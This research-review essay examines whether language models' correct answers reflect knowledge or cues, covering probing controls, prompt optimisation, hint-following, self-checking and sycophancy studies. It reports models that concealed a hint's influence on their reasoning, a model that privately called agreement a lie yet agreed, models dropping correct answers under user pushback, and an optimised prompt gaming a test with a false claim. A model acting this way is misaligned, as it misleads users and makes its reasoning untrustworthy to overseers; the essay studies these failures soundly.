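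Sadrieh compared both methods with existing training methods on four models from two families. When training could change all of a model's parameters, his methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many paraphrases raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce that variation. With half the variation, a user who keeps rewording a question would have fewer different answers to choose from. Those answers could still be wrong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording also has no variation.

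Someone also has to decide which prompts are paraphrases for this kind of training. That is easy for "Please" and "I order you". If a developer also treated the two wind turbine questions as paraphrases, the model would learn to give the same advice whether or not the policy already existed, and users for whom that difference matters would get worse advice.

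## Experiments that separate stored knowledge from cues

Researchers find out where a right answer came from by removing one possible source at a time. They replace the model with an untrained one, delete the subject of the question, swap the instruction for an unrelated one, use new questions, or add a hint that points to a wrong answer.

### A model with nothing to recall

The method grew out of an attempt to count the facts in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks. Researchers gave it sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" from a test set called LAMA. The set covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and official language, with up to 1,000 facts each. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording might retrieve more. They searched for better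 wordings and raised BERT's score from 31.1% to 39.6%.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of the prompt with adjustable vectors and tuned them on 1,000 facts about the same relation, none of which appeared in the test. The score rose to 48.6%. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born, so the gain looked like better retrieval.

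To check whether prompt tuning alone could produce right answers, the three researchers reset all of BERT's parameters to random values and tuned prompts for the random network in the same way. It got 19.9% of the facts right, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same questions. Because the random network had not been trained on any text, its right answers must have come from the tuning facts by way of the prompt. Most of them were the most common answer for the relation. For example, "Antarctica" is correct for 72% of the questions about continents.

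Prompts made of ordinary words can do this too. When the prompt changed from "has the position of" to "has the position of a", the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 10% to 51%. "Bishop" was the correct answer 27% of the time.

Subtracting the random network's 19.9% from the trained BERT's 50.8% leaves about 31%, almost exactly what hand-written prompts achieved. This doesn't show that the tuned prompts retrieved nothing extra, because the trained BERT may have stored many of the facts that the random network got by luck. Zhong and colleagues therefore split the test by difficulty. They counted a fact as easy if a simple statistical model, or a BERT retrained after some or all of its parameters were reset, could predict it from the tuning facts.

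| Prompt | Easy facts right | Hard facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Tuned vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The tuned prompts gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones, so some of the improvement was probably real retrieval, though the hard facts may still follow patterns that the control models didn't learn. The test can't show whether BERT recalled or guessed any particular fact. It does show that, with these prompts, a model without the relevant knowledge is right about one time in five, so a right answer is at most five times as likely from a model that knows the fact as from one that doesn't.

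### Questions without a subject

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) left the trained model unchanged and hid the subject of each prompt, so "Steve Jobs was born in ___" became "___ was born in ___". If BERT were retrieving facts about individual people, hiding their names should have changed its predictions substantially. But for more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers with names correlated at over 0.6 with the distribution without them. The rest of the prompt largely determined which answers were likely, even without a name.

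The same team then built a second test set in which every answer was equally common within each relation. The five most common answers cover 48% of the questions on average in LAMA and 8% in the new set. The five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its replies, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

This explains why some strange prompts did so well. On LAMA's questions about the city where someone worked, the prompt "was born in" scored 40%, while "used to work in" scored 11%. The first prompt is about birthplace, but the cities it makes likely more closely match LAMA's most common answers.

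Accuracy may have fallen partly because BERT lacked some of the facts. A balanced set has more questions with rare answers, and BERT's training text probably contained less about those. BERT may still have stored other facts, since it scored 16.5% and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 2%.

Cao and colleagues also added background sentences, such as "Jobs lives in California," before the question about his birthplace. These helped mainly when they contained the answer. With the answer blanked out, they still helped if BERT could predict the missing word from the rest.

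A chatbot user can run the same test on the bridge question by leaving out the bridge's name. If the model answers 1932 to "I'm fairly sure it was 1932. When did the bridge open?", this shows that the hint alone was enough to produce the answer. The historian prompt, also without the name, should not produce 1932. If it does, 1932 is the model's usual guess for bridges.

### Instructions for the wrong task

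In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) changed only the instruction for a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task correctly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others described a different task or included an irrelevant remark, such as a warning about boiling fish flakes for too long. Webson and Pavlick wrote all the prompts before testing any, so they could not choose which to keep based on the results.

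Models given a few solved examples, even GPT-3, did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Without examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with one that asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had been judging grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored about 53%.

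An instruction about grammar cannot contain the answer to a question about inference, so the answers must have come from T0++. But someone who had tested only the proper instruction would probably have credited its careful wording for the 78%. Testing an irrelevant instruction of similar length alongside the preferred one is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

Some of Webson and Pavlick's results don't fit one explanation they considered, that the models were simply ignoring the instructions. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, and nearly all did much worse when no text joined the two sentences. T0++ also did better on average with proper instructions than with the other kinds. All these models are old, and current chatbots are far more likely to do the task that the instruction describes.

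### Prompts tested on new questions

Choosing a good prompt also requires examples with known answers. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noted that researchers who praised models for learning from a handful of examples had often used many more to pick the prompt. Perez and colleagues used only five solved examples per relation in LAMA to choose among about 12 prompts.

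Across nine models, the selected prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. For most models, they beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time. A published score for the best prompt therefore overstates what someone could achieve with only a few known answers to guide the choice of prompt.

Programs now write and choose prompts. One of the best known is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training questions. It then gives a language model the transcripts, scores and feedback, and the model rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. It returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

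On held-out questions from six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 65.2% and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2% to 54.9%. The prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average, to 62.0%, so they must have contained advice about the tasks that helped both models, such as telling a search system to look for what the first search had missed.

In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues published *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a replication on two newer open models. They tested GEPA and a rival optimiser, SkillOpt, on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, they also simulated how large the best gain would look if none of the new prompts were really better than the original.

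| Optimiser and task | Gain on the questions used to choose the prompt | Typical gain from luck alone | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, mathematics | 6.0 points | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |

The two optimisers made the same gain on the mathematics problems used to choose a prompt, but only GEPA's gain held on the held-out problems. SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 problems, so luck could affect its choice far more than GEPA's, which took three comparisons on 100 problems. The scores are not quite comparable, because GEPA's also rewards a readable format. On the other model, Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA raised held-out accuracy in mathematics from 82.8% to 90.4%. For HotpotQA, it found no prompt better than the original, so it returned the original.

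DeepSeek's gains on held-out mathematics problems came mainly from giving complete final answers in a form the scoring program could read, so the prompt had mostly revealed solutions the model could already produce. Qwen3.8 gained by solving more problems.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a similar loss with their own optimiser. Over 17 runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on held-out ones. In a separate experiment to measure the effect of leaked test questions, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser could see them and 73.4% when it could not. To look for accidental leaks in their main runs, they searched 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the benchmark questions. Three prompts had overlaps, all of them stock phrases, though this search would miss a paraphrase.

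With a small set of questions, it is hard to notice that one prompt is worse than another. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each answered 16 of 24 questions correctly, then differed by ten questions on a held-out set of 120. A prompt that improves the average score can also make many individual answers worse. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimised prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks on new topics, but 147 of those tasks scored lower than before.

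Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, gave a prompt optimiser an incorrect answer key. If its prompts worked by including answers from the key, wrong answers should have lowered accuracy. On three sets of hard questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test accuracy was not significantly lower than with the correct key. The researchers think the optimiser mostly improves format and general habits, such as working in steps. Some comparisons had only five runs, so they could have missed a modest loss in accuracy.

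One of their best prompts raised the score on a set of puzzles about liars and truth-tellers by falsely stating that every puzzle has a definite answer. "Unknown" was occasionally the right answer, but the model gave it too often. Held-out questions cannot expose this trick if they have the same mix of answers as the tuning questions, but a balanced set like the one Cao and colleagues built would.

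### A professor's opinion

Researchers can also add a cue on purpose and see whether the answer follows it, much as Pfungst did with Hans. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, Chua and Evans (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D." They cited a professor because a user's opinion influenced the models less. One of the other hints was a black square beside one option, shown after a series of examples in which the square had marked the correct answer.

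Hints that suggested an answer moved the three reasoning models tested to that answer about 10% to 30% of the time. Random variation and small changes in the prompt alone changed 1% to 5% of answers. The models could presumably answer many of these questions easily, so they probably follow hints more often on questions where they have no stored knowledge of the answer.

Chua and Evans then used GPT-4o to judge whether the written reasoning for each switched answer identified the hint as an influence on that answer. Merely mentioning the professor did not count.

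| Model | Admitted following the professor | Admitted following the black square |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 47% | 17% |
| Best of seven models not trained to reason | 13% | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 but lacks its reasoning training, acknowledged the professor's influence 7% of the time. One of the questions asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the professor backed the Hohokam, the model wrote in one reply that Mississippian seemed the best fit but went with his answer. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and didn't mention him, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a hint.

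Anthropic's later paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint, some of which amounted to cheating. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged using the hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. The acknowledgment rate therefore depends heavily on the hint, and a model's failure to mention a hint is poor evidence that the hint had no effect. Comparing answers with and without the hint is much more reliable.

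Following a professor can be sensible, since professors are often right. But as with the hint about 1932, a right answer obtained this way is little evidence of what the model knows.

### Knowledge that does not come out

So far these controls have mostly given reasons to discount right answers. Other experiments show that a wrong answer can be misleading too.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten small and mid-sized open models to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each number separately, such as the length of each river. Ranking the pairs by these numbers would have been substantially more accurate than the models' direct comparisons, so the models often failed to apply useful information they had.

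The order of the items, their fame, and their names' association with words like "longest" all influenced the models' comparisons. To separate these effects, the researchers built sets of pairs in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. Order had the largest effect, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a simple formula using only such surface features predicted their choices better than their own numerical estimates did. The largest models relied more on their estimates, especially when those were accurate.

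Step-by-step reasoning, which favours neither river, made all the models use their numbers more consistently. The order of the names can also mislead a user who swaps them and then gets the right answer, because the swap may only have moved the longer river to the favoured position.

Stored information can be even harder to reach. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues, measures knowledge by how often right answers rank above wrong ones. The researchers ranked candidate answers first by the probabilities the model gave them, then with a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. Across three open models, the classifier's rankings showed 40% more knowledge on average. In some cases, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

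Like the slave boy in the *Meno*, these models could recognise an answer that they could not generate. However, the classifier learned from labelled answers, so some of the apparent knowledge could be in the classifier, a concern that Zhong and colleagues also raised about tuned prompts. Knowledge that doesn't surface in 1,000 tries is also of little use to someone typing questions into a chatbot.

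A badly formatted answer can hide what a model knows. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered scores without contradicting the task. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for a mathematics competition. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 new problems fell from 76% to 10%. The model could clearly still do mathematics, but most of its replies ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

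These results support the view that a model can store a fact that a given prompt fails to retrieve. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) similarly found that models store more facts than the best single template retrieves. But each of these studies had separate evidence that the model stored the information, such as the river lengths or the scores under a normal prompt.

### Questions that nobody could answer

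The surest way to keep an answer out of a prompt is to ask a question whose answer nobody knows. Such questions used to be a poor test because models could seldom answer them, but in October 2026 models did so in two prominent cases.

The first concerned widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects data online. The standards derive their curves from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. One NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people had spent years searching for it. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found, in under half an hour, that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for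 the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

No questioner could have hinted at this answer or waited for it to come up. The best-known clue, the joke phrase, was wrong, so a model that deferred to its users would have kept looking for a phrase.

The answer is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the generator and compare its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even if someone tried a trillion wrong starting points, the chance of matching a given seed by accident would be about 1 in 10³⁶. The number of failed attempts therefore doesn't matter, as it would for a date or a multiple-choice answer.

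In the second, much larger case, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. The problems were open, so nobody had an answer key, and a single prompt leaves little room for rewording. Because the total is known, readers can also see how often the model made no progress.

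When a model solves a problem thought to be unsolved, a forgotten paper may already contain the solution. The model may then have recalled the solution instead of discovering it, but either way the prompt didn't supply it. The people who wrote the prompts might still have suggested a method in them, so the prompts are worth reading.

Without an answer key, someone has to check each result directly. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. The program verifies every step, so a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the other papers, mathematicians have to read the argument, because a confident tone and tidy layout don't show whether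 it contains a sign error.

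## Experiments on follow-up questions

The professor's opinion and the black square were part of the first prompt, whereas a follow-up comes after the user has seen an answer. A follow-up can therefore give away information even if its wording contains none. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and never repeats a rejected option. The user has the answer key, writes "try again" after each wrong answer and stops at the right one.

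| Answers so far | Chance that the model has reached the right answer, if the user stops there | Chance that the latest answer is right, if the user asks again regardless | Likelihood ratio for a right answer when the user stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 1 |

The third column is for a user who asks again a fixed number of times without looking at the answer key. The model changes its answer just as often, but its chance of being right never improves. The whole gain in the second column therefore comes from the user deciding when to stop. Hans similarly got his signal to stop from the questioner.

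### Who gets the credit

Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes repeated prompting by a person as highly susceptible to the Clever Hans effect. He argues that the model only guesses, and that a person who can tell right solutions from wrong ones steers it towards a right one, perhaps without meaning to. He therefore assigns the credit or blame for the final answer to the person. He also doubts that the method is useful to people who cannot check the answer themselves, who need help most.

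His suspicion came from tests of planning. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks using legal moves. When his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4's score fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. He concluded that GPT-4 was mostly retrieving approximate matches from its training text.

Kambhampati asks three questions about any answer that improves after a follow-up:

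- Does a person write the new prompt, or does a program?
- Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
- Does the new prompt add knowledge about the problem, or does it only ask for another try?

In the leap-year example, a user who knows that the answer is 14 and writes "Don't forget about leap years" adds knowledge. A user who writes only "try again" adds none, so this follow-up looks harmless when judged by the third question. The problem becomes clear under the second question, because the same user also decides when to stop.

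An earlier version of the essay, a column for Communications of the ACM, called this kind of steering "chain of thought prompting". That was a poor label, because the term usually means asking for reasoning steps in the first prompt, before the user has seen any answer. The 2024 version refers instead to people prompting the model iteratively.

His remedy is an external checker, a program that tests each proposed plan against the rules of the problem, writes the follow-up and certifies that the final plan works. Because the checker also determines when the model stops, a right answer is still weak evidence of what the model could do alone. But the checker needs only the rules, not an answer key, so it also works on problems nobody has solved.

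In some cases, the model deserves part of the credit for a correct answer. Choosing one of 15 attempts contributes at most 3.9 bits of information, but specifying a plan of ten moves, with four possible moves at each step, takes 20 bits. If the person said only "wrong" each time, most of the plan must have come from the model. A four-option question takes only two bits to answer, so the person can supply the whole answer.

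### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the argument on a 2023 version of GPT-4. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can solve by elimination, and used 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model had to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. In graph colouring, it had to colour every point in a network so that no two linked points matched. The other two kinds were Blocksworld and a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld.

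In one arrangement, the researchers had GPT-4 propose a solution, then asked it in a separate prompt to check that solution. If it found fault, they included its criticism and all earlier attempts in the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other arrangements, a reliable program checked the solutions. The researchers also sent the original prompt 15 times without feedback.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only that the answer is wrong | Program names the first error | Same prompt 15 times, program picks a right answer | Most common of 15 answers |
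|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four kinds of problem when it checked its own work. In graph colouring, this happened because it discarded correct answers and went on to produce wrong ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. With a reliable checker, scores rose on all four kinds of problem, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received no feedback and just had more tries. Taking the most common answer, which requires no checker, barely improved scores.

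Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly mattered, which is fair for three rows of their results. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 87%, so the model could evidently use a specific correction there. It also gained 15 points by checking itself, so self-criticism sometimes helped even this old model.

The table also shows that GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems when given 15 tries at each. If it had an independent 40% chance on every try at every problem, it would have solved virtually all of them. Some problems were therefore nearly always beyond it, and a user who kept asking about those would not have got a right answer.

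Huang and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2023 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using easier questions such as school mathematics. Asking a model to review its answer helped only when the experimenters used the answer key to decide when to stop. Using the key this way protects every right first answer from revision, but a user who doesn't know which answers are right cannot do it.

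### Newer models without an answer key

By 2026 some models could correct themselves without an answer key. The best evidence comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), in which Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 short conversations, each with a question, an answer and a scripted follow-up. Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks twice, so Huang and Zhang also ran a matching control that left out the user's objection but still asked for the answer again.

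In one set of questions with known answers, a small program repeatedly updates two counters, and the model has to say whether one of them ends above a given threshold. The researchers raised the same objections to right and wrong answers, so the model could not tell from an objection whether its answer was right.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled this well. A mild challenge that named no other answer had an effect 65 percentage points larger on its wrong answers than on its right ones. The model usually redid the calculation. Its replies contained written working 15% of the time without an objection, compared with 70% to 91% after four of the six civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side.

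Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did the opposite. When the user stated the other answer with fair confidence, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. It switched in 98% of the replies that showed no working. In one conversation, Haiku first worked through 54 rounds and reached a value on the correct side of the threshold. After the user objected, it said it was recalculating but showed no working and gave a wrong value on the other side.

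Sonnet 4.6's result contradicts the general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside help. A single "change rate" would hide this by making both models look easily swayed. Some of Sonnet 4.6's gain may come from writing out the steps, since most of the models in this study ran with their reasoning switched off or at a minimum. A first prompt that asked for steps might have produced the right answer without a follow-up.

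Recent results in mathematics are stronger evidence against Kambhampati's wider view that models only retrieve approximate matches. OpenAI's unreleased model produced solutions to open problems, and the people prompting it could not have steered it towards those solutions because they did not have them. His advice about checkers holds up better, since the solutions still needed checking.

For everyday use, the older conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Asking a model to check again may now produce a real correction, especially when the model can redo the work in writing. But a user without an answer key cannot assume that the second answer is better, and some models are more likely to make it worse.

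### Right answers that do not survive an objection

Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues challenged answers from five models in one of their tests of sycophancy. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues tried five kinds of challenge on ten models and found that accuracy fell. In 2025, SycEval used chains of increasingly forceful objections on three models and counted changes towards the right answer separately from changes away from it. A combined count would not distinguish a model that accepts a valid correction from one that abandons a correct answer.

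UNESCO and University College London presented a larger test, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026), the researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, then offered fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models agreed with plainly false claims, such as that climate change is mainly due to something other than carbon dioxide.

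Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first disagreement. This is a share of the changes, not of all answers. If it covers the same answers as the fall in accuracy, about 25 to 28 of every 100 answers changed at the first objection.

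Those early changes are the clearest cases of models giving in, because the user had offered no reason to change the answer. A change after fabricated evidence is harder to judge, because a model that cannot look up a cited study may reasonably give it some weight, though it should not drop a well-established fact because of one study. The researchers challenged only right answers in this test, so it cannot show how often the same models would have accepted a valid correction.

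A user's persistence also has a large effect. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a stubborn but mistaken user for up to 25 turns, including the opening question. Each tested model had 200 conversations. Half opened with a question based on a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, and half with a question based on a stereotype. The simulated user wrote one sentence at a time, replied to what the tested model had just written and could choose from 24 tactics, including flawed logic and emotional appeals.

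A judge model scored every reply. A conversation counted as a collapse only if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions did not count. A person who labelled 100 replies agreed with the judge on 88.

| Model | No correct answer at the start, false beliefs | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | By turn 25, stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
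| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |

The collapse rates for false beliefs include the questions that a model got wrong at the start. Without those, GPT-5.6 Terra gave up 63 of 98 correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91 of 94. (Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own figures may be biased.)

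Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and each conversation ended at the first collapse. The figures therefore measure whether a determined user can get the wanted answer at least once, much like the chance of finding a particular falsehood within ten tries. They don't measure how often models mislead a user who objects once and then accepts the reply.

The model often still had the right answer when it gave in. Where researchers could read the reasoning a model wrote before its reply, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro held out until turn 12. It then wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

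A wrong answer after an objection is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Extra reasoning does not reliably prevent collapse. Two versions of the small open model Olmo-3-7B, one trained to reason before answering and one not, had collapsed about equally often on false beliefs by turn 25 (88% and 90%). On stereotypes, the reasoning version collapsed more often (62% compared with 44%).

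### Questions spread over several messages

A long conversation can make a model's answers worse even if the user never objects to them. Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models did markedly worse when users revealed the details of a task over several messages than when the first message contained them all. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and then build on it, because it had become part of the prompt.

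Users can therefore improve an answer without supplying it by opening a new conversation and putting all the details in the first message. If the model then answers correctly, and the user has added nothing learned from the wrong answers, the old conversation was probably contributing to the errors. A user who has spent six messages correcting a model will find it hard to leave those corrections out of the new message.

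### Telling a correction from a concession

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when a second answer is better on average than the first. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model gets a fraction *a* of them right at first. After an objection, it changes a fraction *h* of its right answers and a fraction *b* of its wrong ones. Every changed wrong answer becomes right, and every changed right answer becomes wrong, so the change in accuracy is

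(1 − a)b − ah.

Accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so b must be more than nine times h.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an objection then makes it change 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The model clearly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it loses nine right answers and gains five, so its score drops to 86. A changed answer has only a 5 in 14 chance of being right, while an unchanged one is right 94% of the time. In this example, an objection works better as a test of the first answer than as a way of getting a second, and a user who sees the answer change has reason to check elsewhere.

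To measure these rates, Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with a passage meant to settle it. After the model answered, they either asked it to reflect, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave no reason and disagreed with whatever the model had answered, so its disagreement carried no information about which answers were right.

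When the supposed expert disagreed, all five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Together they changed their answers 1,887 times, and 70% of these changes were from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its right answers when the expert disagreed and 10.0% when an assistant with no stated expertise did.

A smaller test of four newer models used 250 questions and somewhat different prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model in either group to pass the threshold, and the only one whose accuracy did not fall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not pass, although they were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. These figures are for questions with two possible answers. The threshold is higher with four, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

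The type of objection also matters, and its effect varies by model. On moral questions without an answer key, Huang and Zhang compared objections that stated the opposite view with ones that only questioned the answer. A model's rank for susceptibility to one kind was almost unrelated to its rank for the other. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge moved it by 5. For Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13. Leaving the preferred answer out of a follow-up removes an obvious cue, but some models will still change their answers.

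Models also changed their answers much more on questions where they had been close to undecided. Sonnet 5 shifted by about 25 points across all the moral questions, but by 92 points on the ten where its first answers had been most divided. Users are especially likely to ask follow-ups about difficult questions, where very little pressure may be enough to change a model's answer.

One sign of a real correction is that the follow-up brought new evidence. An error message from running code qualifies, because it comes from outside the conversation and the user can pass it on without knowing the solution. A page from a contract that the model had not seen would also qualify. Encouragingly, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning nearly removed Claude Sonnet's tendency to go along with the assumptions in a debate question, but still let its answers shift with evidence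 for or against.

In another test, Tang and Lin had GPT-4o-mini write short arguments for each answer, based on the passage that the models already had. These arguments did not necessarily contain new evidence, but adding one to the expert's disagreement raised the rate at which models changed their answers by 13 to 36 percentage points. The longer prompts differed in other ways too, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a fluent argument for the wrong answer can evidently lead a model to change its answer even when the passage it was given supports the right one.

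The other sign is that a model changes a wrong answer more readily than a right one when challenged. Users can check for this difference without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model says that there are 13 days from 20 February to 5 March 2028, then changes to 14 when the user asks, "Are you sure?" The user can start a new conversation with 14 as the model's first answer and send the same challenge. If the model now changes to 13, it is responding to the challenge, and neither answer deserves much trust. If it keeps 14, that is evidence for 14.

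How strongly surviving a challenge favours an answer depends on the model. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 worked answers to 21 of the counter problems, some correct and some with one planted mistake. After one of the challenges, it abandoned 57% of the faulty answers and 6% of the correct ones. If those rates applied to the calendar question and the two tests were independent, a model that abandoned 13 and kept 14 would favour 14 by about 21 to 1. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view, so the same result after that kind of objection would favour 13.

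## Studies of people putting questions to chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts and knew the correct answers. Ordinary users usually ask because they do not know the answer, so they are unlikely to reveal it in the prompt. However, they may leave out information the model needs, and they may not recognise a correct answer.

### Medical advice with and without a user

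*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, measured how much is lost in this way. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to treat as their own. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

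Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions without a user, and collected 600 responses from each.

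| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

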